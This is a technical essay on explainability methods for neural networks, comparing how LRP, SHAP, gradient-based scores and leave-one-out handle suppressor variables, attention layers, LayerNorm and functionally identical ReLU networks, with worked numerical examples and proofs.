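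Removal tests support the opposite conclusion, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show with formulas for a similar classifier in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). In the two-input example, let the signal be 1 or −1 with equal probability and let the noise have mean 0 and variance 1. Setting the second weight to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, and setting the first to zero raises it to 2. A test based on lost accuracy therefore rewards a method for giving the suppressor a substantial score. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-input example, and the phrase "false-positive attributions" in its title presupposes the signal criterion.

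One reply is that the model does use the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues question even this, describing the model in a nearly identical example as invariant to changes in the suppressor. Their description is correct when the noise itself changes, because both inputs then change together. If the noise rises from 2 to 5, the inputs go from (3, 2) to (6, 5) and the output stays at 1. But editing only the second input, from (3, 2) to (3, 5), lowers the output from 1 to −2.

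Someone debugging the model needs to know about the second kind of change. Deleting the suppressor would leave an output of $y + n$, which varies with the noise. In the medical example, removing sex from the model would make its output depend on sex. Wilming and colleagues accept that scores for influence on the model may help with debugging, but argue that interpreting them safely requires knowing how the inputs vary together.

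Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both aims, although they do not discuss suppressors. They compare two versions of SHAP. The interventional version breaks the link between known and missing features, while the observational version fills in missing features using their correlations with known ones. On a loan model, applicants reduced their predicted risk of default faster by changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest. On gene data with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the observational version recovered more of the causal genes from a model that used only some of the correlated genes. Chen and colleagues conclude that the right version depends on the application. But their loan experiment measured only the model's prediction, and changing a suppressor can lower the predicted risk without making anyone more likely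 to repay.

Nor does being true to the data guarantee a score of zero for the suppressor. Suppose the signal and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Knowing only that $x_1 = 3$, we should expect an output of 1.5. Knowing only $x_2$ we should expect 0, and knowing both we get 1. Observational SHAP averages each input's effect over the two orders in which we could learn them:

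$$a_1 = \tfrac12\big(1.5 + 1\big) = 1.25, \qquad a_2 = \tfrac12\big(0 + (1 - 1.5)\big) = -0.25$$

Interventional SHAP gives 3 and −2, like LRP, and the signal criterion requires 1 and 0.

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) use a diabetes test to explain scores like this −0.25. Blood glucose rises with both diabetes and a carbohydrate-rich breakfast. In their simplified formula, a reading of 125 could come from 100 grams of carbohydrate and no diabetes, or from diabetes and no breakfast. Among people with the same reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so observational SHAP gives breakfast a negative association with the disease. Martin and Haufe instead calculate what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly, which cuts its link to both causes. Breakfast then gets no importance, but the calculation requires knowing what causes what.

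They also acknowledge that testing features one at a time is not enough. Let two independent inputs each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the target be their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, so the statistical association property requires both scores to be zero, even though the two inputs together determine the target. Martin and Haufe give this example with Bernoulli inputs, which normally take the values 0 or 1. The example fails for those values because learning that one input is 1 raises the probability that the product is 1 from ¼ to ½.

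### A classifier for which no score is right at every distance

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, use a classifier with one feature that responds to values far from zero, as an anomaly detector might:

$$C(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^2}}$$

The model outputs 0.56 at −0.5, 0.5 at 0 and 0.73 at 1. The sign criterion requires a positive score to mean that the output rises and falls with the feature, and a negative score to mean the reverse. At −0.5, the score should be negative for a move to 0, which lowers the output, but positive for a move to 1, which raises it. A negative score is right for upward moves shorter than 1, because the output at 0.5 is the same as at −0.5. At −0.05, it is right only for upward moves shorter than 0.1. The criterion therefore makes sense only if it specifies how far the feature moves.

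A score of zero seems to avoid the contradiction only because the basic version of the criterion places no requirement on zero scores. A method that gives every input of every model a zero would satisfy this version, read literally, at every distance. The claim that no method can satisfy the criterion at every distance therefore needs the stronger version that Potyka and colleagues also define, in which a zero means that the output does not change. Anyone who writes a new criterion should first test it on a method that always returns zero.

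For this classifier, changing the criterion also reverses the ranking of familiar methods. At −0.5 the derivative is about −0.25, so the plain gradient has the correct sign for small moves, while gradient times input, at about +0.12, has the wrong sign. With a baseline of zero, leave-one-out and integrated gradients both give about +0.06, because the output is higher at −0.5 than at 0. If the criterion is agreement in sign with leave-one-out, gradient times input passes and the plain gradient fails.

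Potyka and colleagues add a criterion for the size of a score. The score times a small change in the feature must predict the change in output, with an error that shrinks faster than the change in the feature. They prove that only the gradient satisfies this, which follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative. They also trained logistic regression on three datasets and compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by the model's weights. The gradient necessarily had a correlation of 1 on all three, while SHAP had 0.17, −0.07 and 0.27. These low correlations do not show that SHAP's scores are wrong. On a linear model, interventional SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so even a feature with a huge weight scores zero when its value is average.

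### Why conservation is not fidelity

Conservation fixes only the total, so it leaves open how to divide that total among the inputs. Each row below shows one way to divide the output of 1 in the signal-and-noise example, and each corresponds to a different assumption about which part of the input is signal. Kindermans and colleagues developed PatternAttribution to learn the signal from data.

| Assumption about the signal | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
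|---|---|---|---|
| The whole input (epsilon rule) | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Lies along the weight vector | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learned from data (PatternAttribution) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lies in the second input alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Kindermans and colleagues point out that infinitely many such rules exist. The rule in the last row conserves relevance but assigns all of it to the input that contains only noise.

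Scores can also be accurate without adding up to the output, as with leave-one-out on the minimum of two inputs. Their sum can be much larger than the output. On the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), leave-one-out gives each input a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 while the output is 1. With ten factors, all equal to 1, the scores add up to 10 and the output is still 1.

The total that the attributions must sum to also needs a definition. Sarpong and Commey state that layer-wise conservation implies completeness, but this holds only if the baseline output is zero, since completeness subtracts that output from the total. For the earlier neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and a constant of 1, a rule that conserves relevance among the inputs distributes 4, while completeness requires 3 if the baseline sets both inputs to zero.

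### Can every failure be blamed on the question?

In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported failures come from using a method for a question it was not designed to address. For the product at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives ½ and ½ from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Both results are correct because each is for a different comparison. Sarpong and Commey would count dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the researcher does not state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

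This is a good defence of SHAP against the comparison with logistic regression weights. But applied without limits, it would protect any method from any counterexample, because every score is right if the question is only what the algorithm returns. Haufe and colleagues make this complaint about LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input. They object that its creators never defined the correct features independently of the algorithm.

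A method remains falsifiable if its defenders state the question it is meant to answer in terms of the model. Bach and colleagues wanted a positive LRP score to mean evidence for the output. The version that leaves the constant out of the denominator can flip the sign, so it can give a wrong answer to its designers' own question, whatever baseline is chosen.

Disagreement between methods with different settings can reflect the model, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they write that it reflects only the settings. With a baseline of zero, a disagreement between leave-one-out and integrated gradients shows that the model is not linear. On the product, leave-one-out gives (1, 1) and integrated gradients gives (½, ½) because the model's two inputs interact.

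Attribution results are harder to defend when they look bad under several criteria. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that attribution scores for images depended mainly on structural properties unrelated to the associations the models had learned and used. Such scores do not identify the signal, and anyone defending them would have to show that they describe the model's computation in some other way.

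### What to fix before calculating the scores

Haufe and colleagues warn that developers can make their own method look especially faithful by choosing a metric that suits it. A critic can likewise choose a metric that makes the method look unfaithful. An author can guard against both by settling four things before calculating any scores. In the signal-and-noise example, each of the four can change the verdict. Criteria that compare two networks, such as implementation invariance, need the same choices for both.

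The first choice is the input space. Suppose the inputs are the signal and the noise themselves, and a first layer computes $x_1$ and $x_2$ from them. The epsilon rule passes 3 units back to $x_1$ and splits them into 1 for the signal and 2 for the noise. It also passes −2 back through $x_2$ to the noise. The totals are 1 for the signal and 0 for the noise, as the signal criterion requires. The same choice arises in arguments about Transformers, where the inputs can be either tokens or token-position pairs.

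The baseline matters just as much. If the noise averages 2 and the signal averages 0, both inputs average 2. Replacing each input with its average instead of zero gives leave-one-out scores of 1 and 0. The epsilon rule still gives 3 and −2, so it no longer agrees with leave-one-out.

The author also has to define removal. Setting $x_2$ alone to zero changes the output from 1 to 3, but taking the noise out of both inputs leaves the output at 1. Removal can also mean replacing the input with a value drawn from the data or retraining the model without it, though retraining produces a different model from the one whose scores are being examined. If the criterion uses small changes instead of removal, the author has to state their size, as the one-feature classifier shows.

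Finally, the author must say whether the criterion applies to the sign, rank or size of the scores. With a signal of 1 and noise of 2, LRP ranks the informative input first, as the signal criterion requires, and only the sizes are wrong. With noise of −2, the inputs are −1 and −2, the output is still 1, and the scores are −1 and 2, so LRP ranks the suppressor first and gives the informative input a negative score. For a signal of 1, the ranking is wrong whenever the noise is below −0.5, which happens about 31% of the time if the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

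## Proving that a propagation rule fails inside an attention layer

LRP researchers have used proofs about a single layer to reject several of one another's rules for Transformers. In each proof, they isolate the layer, use variables instead of specific weights, and test whether the rule conserves relevance, meaning that the total entering the layer equals the total leaving it. Such a proof can cover almost every input to the layer, so it establishes more than a single worked example does.

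Most of the difficulty comes from attention, the layer that lets each token collect information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's numbers by learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. One token's query times another token's key gives a matching score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights. In matrix form,

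$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. A layer usually runs several of these calculations side by side, and each one is a head.

A head with one query and two tokens is small enough to work out by hand. Let the query be 1, the keys $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) and 0, and the values 4 and 8. The logits are then $\ln 3$ and 0, the attention weights are ¾ and ¼, and the output is $\tfrac34 \times 4 + \tfrac14 \times 8 = 3 + 2 = 5$.

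### Doubled relevance in a matrix product

The epsilon rule was designed for neurons that multiply their inputs by fixed weights. In $O = AV$, both factors depend on the input, so both need relevance. Applying the rule twice, once treating $A$ as fixed to score $V$ and once treating $V$ as fixed to score $A$, assigns too much relevance in the small head. The values get 3 and 2, and the attention weights also get 3 and 2, for a total of 10 when the output is only 5.

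Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, proved that this always happens. If $R_{jp}$ is the relevance of the output $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$, the two applications give

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}, \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}.$$

Summing the first expression over all entries of $A$ turns each numerator into $O_{jp}$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\sum_{j,p} R_{jp}$. The second expression has the same sum, so together they return twice the relevance that came in.

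The proof shows more than the lemma's claim that conservation fails "in general". The calculation assumes nothing about $A$ and $V$ except that no entry of $O$ is zero, so relevance doubles on every such input. Achtibat and colleagues extended the proof to a nonzero stabiliser, which makes the factor approximately 2, and to a variant of LRP that counts only positive contributions.

Doubling every score would leave their ranking unchanged. But a Transformer adds each attention layer's input to its output through a skip connection, and relevance that travels along the skip connection does not double. If attention and the skip connection each contribute 5 to a sum of 10, attention ends up with 10 units of relevance and the skip connection with 5.

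Chefer and colleagues restore the total relevance by rescaling, giving each factor a share proportional to the absolute value of its summed relevance. In a matrix product the two sums are equal, so each factor gets half. They apply the same rescaling to skip connections because the scores there can become very large, even though addition conserves relevance. For example, if the skip connection carries 1,000 and the layer adds −999, the output is 1, and the epsilon rule divides one unit of relevance into 1,000 and −999.

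Chefer and colleagues treat these large scores as a numerical instability, and their rescaling replaces them with about 0.5 each. But 1,000 and −999 are the leave-one-out values. Removing the −999 would raise the output from 1 to 1,000, so a score of +0.5 has the wrong sign. The rescaling can't avoid this error, because their second lemma guarantees that each term's summed relevance lies between zero and the total. When the total is positive, no term can have negative summed relevance, even if it lowers the output.

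### Lost relevance in LayerNorm

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found that gradient times input, which matches the epsilon rule on ReLU networks, breaks conservation in two parts of the Transformer, LayerNorm and attention. Both proofs are short once we know from calculus that the scores that gradient times input gives to a layer's inputs add up to the rate at which the final output changes when all those inputs grow by the same proportion. The layer therefore conserves relevance if raising its inputs by 1% raises its outputs by 1%.

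LayerNorm keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady scale. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \delta}}$$

The constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. (Ali and colleagues write it as $\epsilon$, but it has nothing to do with the stabiliser in the epsilon rule.) Multiplying every input by $t$ multiplies the numerator by $t$ and the variance by $t^2$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives $y_i\,\delta/(\delta + \mathrm{Var}(x))$, and so

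$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}(x)} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and a $\delta$ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through the layer. The result holds for every input and for any network that follows the layer. This is expected because LayerNorm is designed to cancel changes of scale.

However, the formula describes only the total, which can be near zero even when individual scores are large, if they have opposite signs. Suppose the inputs are 2, 0 and −2, $\delta$ is ignored, and the network's output is the first normalised value, 1.22. Gradient times input gives scores of 0.20, 0 and −0.20, which add up to zero even though the first and last are not negligible.

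### The covariance term in attention

Attention fails the same test for a different reason. Raising the query, the keys and the values by 1% raises each logit by about 2%, because a logit is a product of a query and a key. The attention weights then shift towards the tokens with larger logits. Ali and colleagues write $x_i$ for the tokens that the head averages, $x'_j$ for the tokens that supply the queries, $y_j$ for the head's outputs and $f$ for the network's output. Their result is

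$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)$ is the covariance between the logits $q$ and the tokens, weighted by the attention that query $j$ pays to each token. In the small head, the token with the larger logit has the smaller value, so the covariance is negative, at −0.82. Gradient times input therefore assigns $5 - 2 \times 0.82 \approx 3.35$ in total.

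Ali and colleagues state this result for logits and tokens that are both centred, meaning that each has an average of zero under the attention weights, but the proof does not need this assumption. In their appendix, the tokens and the queries each contribute an extra term. One is the average of $q\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$ and the other is the average of $(q - \mathbb{E}[q])\,x$. Centring gives the two terms the same form, so they add up to twice the covariance. They add up to the same amount without centring, because each term equals the covariance for any logits and tokens.

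The centring assumption is far more restrictive than it looks. The average of the tokens under the attention weights is the head's output, so if that average were zero, the proposition would apply only to heads that output zero. The small head is not centred, since its values average 5 and its logits average 0.82, but the formula still gives the right total.

Unlike the other two failures, this one does not always occur. If all the logits or all the tokens are equal, the covariance is zero and gradient times input conserves relevance. Ali and colleagues argue that the covariance is likely to be nonzero in practice because the logits are computed from the tokens.

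### The rules of CP-LRP and AttnLRP

Ali and colleagues respond by treating the attention weights, and the number that LayerNorm divides by, as constants. Both layers are then linear, and the epsilon rule conserves relevance in them. With $p_{ij}$ for the weight that query $j$ gives to token $i$, the attention rule is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j).$$

The method assigns no relevance to queries and keys. It needs almost no new code, because a developer only has to mark the queries and keys as constants when computing derivatives and then run ordinary gradient times input. This doesn't change the network's predictions. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for "conservative propagation".

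Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP cannot explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Their AttnLRP sends relevance to both factors of a product and divides it equally. They justify the equal split with the Shapley value, the method from economics that averages each input's effect over every order of adding the inputs. With zero as the baseline, a product stays at zero until the last factor arrives, so all $N$ factors play the same role and each gets $1/N$. For attention this gives

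$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{jp},$$

and the same expression summed over $j$ for $V_{ip}$. These are the scores that Chefer and colleagues get for a matrix product by rescaling, so the two methods differ elsewhere.

The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. If $z_i$ is a logit and $a_i$ the resulting weight, the AttnLRP rule is

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big(R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k)\Big).$$

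This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. For LayerNorm, AttnLRP keeps the solution of Ali and colleagues. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) shows that all of AttnLRP can run as gradient times input on a lightly modified program. In the paper's timings, this version ran between 1.5 and 2 times as fast as the original software. It also provides a simple way to check a hand calculation.

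The table gives the scores for the small head. It omits the second key because that key is zero and gets a score of zero in every row.

| Method | First value | Second value | First key | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 3.35 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 2.09 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

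Only CP-LRP passes on all 5 units. AttnLRP loses more than half of them, although its authors reject earlier rules for breaking conservation.

### Does softmax have a constant term?

The missing 2.91 units go to a constant term that Achtibat and colleagues attribute to the softmax. When all $N$ logits are zero, the softmax still outputs $1/N$ for each token, much as a neuron with a bias has an output when its inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues therefore treat the constant like a bias, letting it absorb relevance and counting the absorbed share as preserved. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, say that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance between the layer's outputs and inputs, but that the constant justifies the loss. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the AttnLRP rules and presents conservation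 as a central property of LRP, but this is true of AttnLRP only if the constant's share is counted.

According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ali and colleagues think a linear approximation of a nonlinear layer should normally have no constant term. Achtibat and colleagues agree about LayerNorm and matrix products, which output zero when their inputs are zero, but disagree about the softmax. In the small head, the equal split sends 2.5 units to the attention weights, 1.5 to the first and 1 to the second. There are four ways to pass these units on to the logits.

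| Treatment of the softmax | First logit (1.10) | Second logit (0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant absorbs relevance (AttnLRP) | −0.41 | 0 | −0.41 |
| Constant's share split equally | 1.04 | 1.46 | 2.5 |
| Each weight's relevance passed straight to its logit | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Constant left out | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The first logit shifts attention toward the token with the smaller value. Setting this logit to zero would make the attention weights equal and raise the output from 5 to 6, so by leave-one-out its score should be negative. But all three conserving treatments give it a positive score. Any rule that conserves relevance and gives a logit of zero a score of zero must do the same, because it has to assign all 2.5 units to the first logit.

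The treatments in the two middle rows also assign relevance to a logit whose value is zero, which makes the scores explode at the next step. The same can happen when a neuron's bias is split equally. When Achtibat and colleagues tried both treatments on the 2023 language model LLaMa 2-7b, the scores ranged from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, they stayed between −4 and 4.

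*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* raises two objections to propagating relevance through the softmax at all. One is that equal logits produce equal attention weights by default, so LRP spreads relevance evenly over inputs that had no effect. This objection applies to the equal split of the constant but not to the AttnLRP rule, which multiplies each score by the logit and so assigns no relevance to logits of zero.

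The other objection is that the rule relies on the slope of the softmax at one point, whereas removing a logit is a large change. This objection is correct, and the small head shows that the rule can overstate or understate a logit's effect. If both logits are 10, the output is 6, and AttnLRP gives the logits −5 and 5, while leave-one-out gives −2 and 2. Raising both logits to 100 makes the AttnLRP scores ten times as large but leaves the leave-one-out values unchanged. If the logits are 20 and 0, the softmax is almost flat and the first logit's score is practically zero, although setting that logit to zero would raise the output from 4 to 6. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge the flat case but point out that inside an attention layer the values still receive their half of the relevance, so the flow does not stop.

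### From broken conservation to low fidelity

*Revisiting LRP* lists two principles behind LRP's rules, conservation and the avoidance of numerical instability. Neither principle tests whether the relevance scores accurately describe what a layer does, so proving that a rule doubles or loses relevance does not settle whether its scores are inaccurate.

In the table of methods above, gradient times input violates conservation, yet its scores are the closest to leave-one-out. LayerNorm is a clearer example. The scores below are for the inputs 2, 0 and −2, with the first normalised value as the output.

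| Method | Input 2 | Input 0 | Input −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| CP-LRP and AttnLRP | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.52 | 0 | −0.19 | 0.33 |

Setting the third input to zero shrinks the standard deviation and raises the output from 1.22 to 1.41. Gradient times input gives that input a negative score, as does leave-one-out. The conserving rule gets the sign wrong because it treats the standard deviation as fixed. All the quantities vary continuously around this example, so the sign error remains under small changes to the inputs.

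These results do not show that gradient times input is the better method for Transformers. In the attention head, the comparison depends on scoring keys and values separately. If each token's key and value are treated as one unit, setting the first token to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 2. Gradient times input, CP-LRP and AttnLRP all rank the first token higher, so all three fail by that criterion.

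Proving that a propagation rule violates conservation counts against the method's fidelity only if violating conservation makes explanations less faithful. Ali and colleagues argue that it does, because when some heads gain relevance and others lose it, the explanation over- or under-represents those heads. That is plausible, but how much it distorts the final scores has to be measured.

Their experiments suggest that one of the two failures they proved is more harmful than the other. They started from a text made of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens from highest to lowest score, and recorded the probability of the correct class as they went. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. They also tested each repair separately. The table shows the results on two collections of film reviews.

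| Layers with the new rule | IMDB | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (gradient times input) | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| LayerNorm only | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets, with most of the gain coming from the LayerNorm rule. The attention rule alone made the result slightly worse on two datasets, even though it removes the covariance term.

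### Tests on trained models

Achtibat and colleagues published the main comparison of AttnLRP with CP-LRP in 2024. They ran the perturbation test on tokens or image patches twice, once from the highest attribution score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better. On LLaMa 2-7b with IMDB reviews, the area was 1.72 for CP-LRP and 2.50 for AttnLRP. On predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, it was 7.85 for CP-LRP and 10.93 for AttnLRP.

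The choice of attention rules hardly mattered for images. On ViT-B-16, a Transformer image classifier, CP-LRP scored 6.06 and AttnLRP 6.19 when both used the gamma rule in the ordinary linear layers. The gamma rule reduces noise by giving extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. CP-LRP scored only 2.53 with the epsilon rule in those layers, so changing the rule outside attention added 3.53 points, while changing the rules inside it added 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in vision Transformers when speed matters.

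AttnLRP's advantage in text did not hold everywhere either. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* ran a similar removal test on BERT, an older language model. CP-LRP beat AttnLRP on IMDB, 6.75 to 6.36, while AttnLRP narrowly led on SST, 0.83 to 0.79. The paper also found that CP-LRP correlates better with leave-one-out.

Arras and colleagues used grammar as the standard instead of removals. They took about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, with at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A model that chooses correctly should be relying on the subject, so the subject should get the highest scores. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit is a rival method that also treats attention weights as constants but does not trace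 relevance back through the layers between the attention layers. The plain gradient is the size of the derivative, not multiplied by the input.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
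| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient times input did badly on all three models, and on GPT-2 it was no better than chance. This fits the proofs of Ali and colleagues. Conservation does not explain the other results in the table. The plain gradient does not satisfy conservation, yet it tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base. CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP on GPT-2 and worse on the other two models, and larger versions of the three models showed the same pattern. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differed between models, since the architectures share most of their components.

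The grammatical standard is also imperfect, because a model can choose the right verb by relying on a word other than the subject. Arras and colleagues scored only the cases where the models chose the right verb, which were 92% to 97% of the total, but this doesn't remove the problem. They also had to discard one of their four measures, which required positive scores on the subject and zero or negative scores everywhere else. AttnLRP, CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit all did worse than random scores on that measure. Arras and colleagues concluded that the requirement was wrong, though a critic of LRP could have presented the same numbers as a refutation.

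More recent work chooses the rule by experiment. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) studies Transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells, and measures fidelity by masking the highest-scoring genes. The CP-LRP attention rule was part of the best combination for a model built on Google's Gemma 2, but AttnLRP did better for a sister model built on the language model Pythia. In a third model, STATE, swapping the rules barely changed the ranking of the genes, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of computing the scores.

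## Comparing two networks that compute the same function

A critic can prove a method wrong without knowing the correct scores by comparing two networks. Suppose the networks return the same output for every input, but the method gives them different scores at one input. Leave-one-out values depend only on outputs, so they are the same for both networks, and the method can match them on at most one. The argument works for any fidelity criterion that allows only one correct list of scores per function, but not for criteria that refer to a network's internal steps.

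### The ReLU pair

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues used such a pair to show that LRP violates their axiom of implementation invariance. The two networks are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

Both networks subtract 1, but $f$ does it in the output neuron and $g$ in a hidden neuron. If $x_1 \ge 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, and the rest of the calculation is identical. If $x_1 < 1$, the first expression is negative and the second is zero. Subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is never negative, leaves both at zero or below, so both networks output 0.

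At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. Suppose LRP leaves constants out of the denominator. In $f$, the output neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so the inputs get $\tfrac32 \times 1 = 1.5$ and $-\tfrac12 \times 1 = -0.5$. In $g$, the contributions are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the inputs get 2 and −1. The table also includes the other bias conventions and three more methods. DeepLIFT, which is related to LRP, propagates differences from a baseline input. All baselines here are zero.

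| Method | Scores on $f$ | Scores on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant left out of the denominator | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constant's share split equally | 2.5, −1.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, constant absorbs relevance | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

The scores in the equal-split row depend on $x_1$ being the only input to the hidden neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. Equal splitting gives a share even to inputs that contribute nothing, so connecting $x_2$ to that neuron with a weight of zero changes the scores on $g$ to 2.5 and −1.5.

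The failure does not depend on the constant being 1 or the input being (3, 1). Replace the constant in both networks with any $c > 0$, and the same proof shows that they are equal. When $x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 > x_2 + c$, leaving the constant out of the denominator gives scores that differ between the networks by

$$\frac{c\,x_2}{x_1 - x_2}$$

for each input. At (3, 1) with $c = 1$ this is 0.5. The violation therefore covers an open set of inputs and constants, with both networks changing together. But it can be small. At (100, 1) the difference is about 0.01. On this whole set the first input gets a positive score and the second a negative one in both networks, so a criterion concerned only with sign or rank would not detect any difference.

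Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which guarantees that gradients multiplied layer by layer equal the gradient of the whole function. They argue that LRP and DeepLIFT replace gradients with ratios of finite differences, which don't follow this rule in general. The formula they give to show this is actually an equality, because the middle difference cancels, so finite differences do compose correctly along a single chain of neurons. The problem starts when a neuron combines several inputs. This is consistent with the formula for the gap, which is zero when $x_2 = 0$.

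### The version of LRP that passes

When the constant absorbs relevance, the two networks receive the same scores. In $f$, the output neuron divides its relevance into 3, −1 and −1, and the last share goes to the constant. In $g$, the output neuron passes 2 to the first hidden neuron. That neuron has a contribution of 3 and a constant of −1, so it passes 3 to the input and −1 to the constant.

The equality between the epsilon rule and gradient times input on ReLU networks, which Ancona and colleagues proved for this convention, explains the agreement. It follows from a more general result. Let $\varphi$ be the nonlinear function that a neuron applies to its sum $z$. Their Proposition 1 states that the epsilon rule multiplies each input by a modified derivative, in which the ratio $\varphi(z)/z$ replaces the slope $\varphi'(z)$ at every neuron. The proof works backward from the output. Suppose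 the relevance of neuron $j$ is its activation $\varphi(z_j)$ times a modified derivative $D_j$. An input $x_i$ with weight $w_{ij}$ then receives

$$\frac{w_{ij}x_i}{z_j}\,\varphi(z_j)\,D_j = x_i \cdot w_{ij}\,\frac{\varphi(z_j)}{z_j}\,D_j$$

from that neuron. Adding up these shares over $j$ gives $x_i$ times the modified derivative one layer further down, and the argument repeats. It requires the $z_j$ in the denominator to include the constant and the stabiliser to be negligible.

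For a ReLU, $\varphi(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. This equals the slope, so the modified derivative is the ordinary gradient. A gradient depends only on the function, so two ReLU networks that compute the same function must get the same scores wherever no neuron's sum is exactly zero. The 2017 pair is therefore a counterexample to two bias conventions but cannot be one to the third, which the original LRP formula uses. The third convention still has the weaknesses of gradient times input.

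Sarpong and Commey write that LRP is implementation-invariant only for the standard rules on specific architecture families. This is nearly correct, but the basic rule in their taxonomy omits the bias from the denominator, and that version fails on $f$ and $g$. A correct statement has to specify how the rule treats the bias as well as the architecture.

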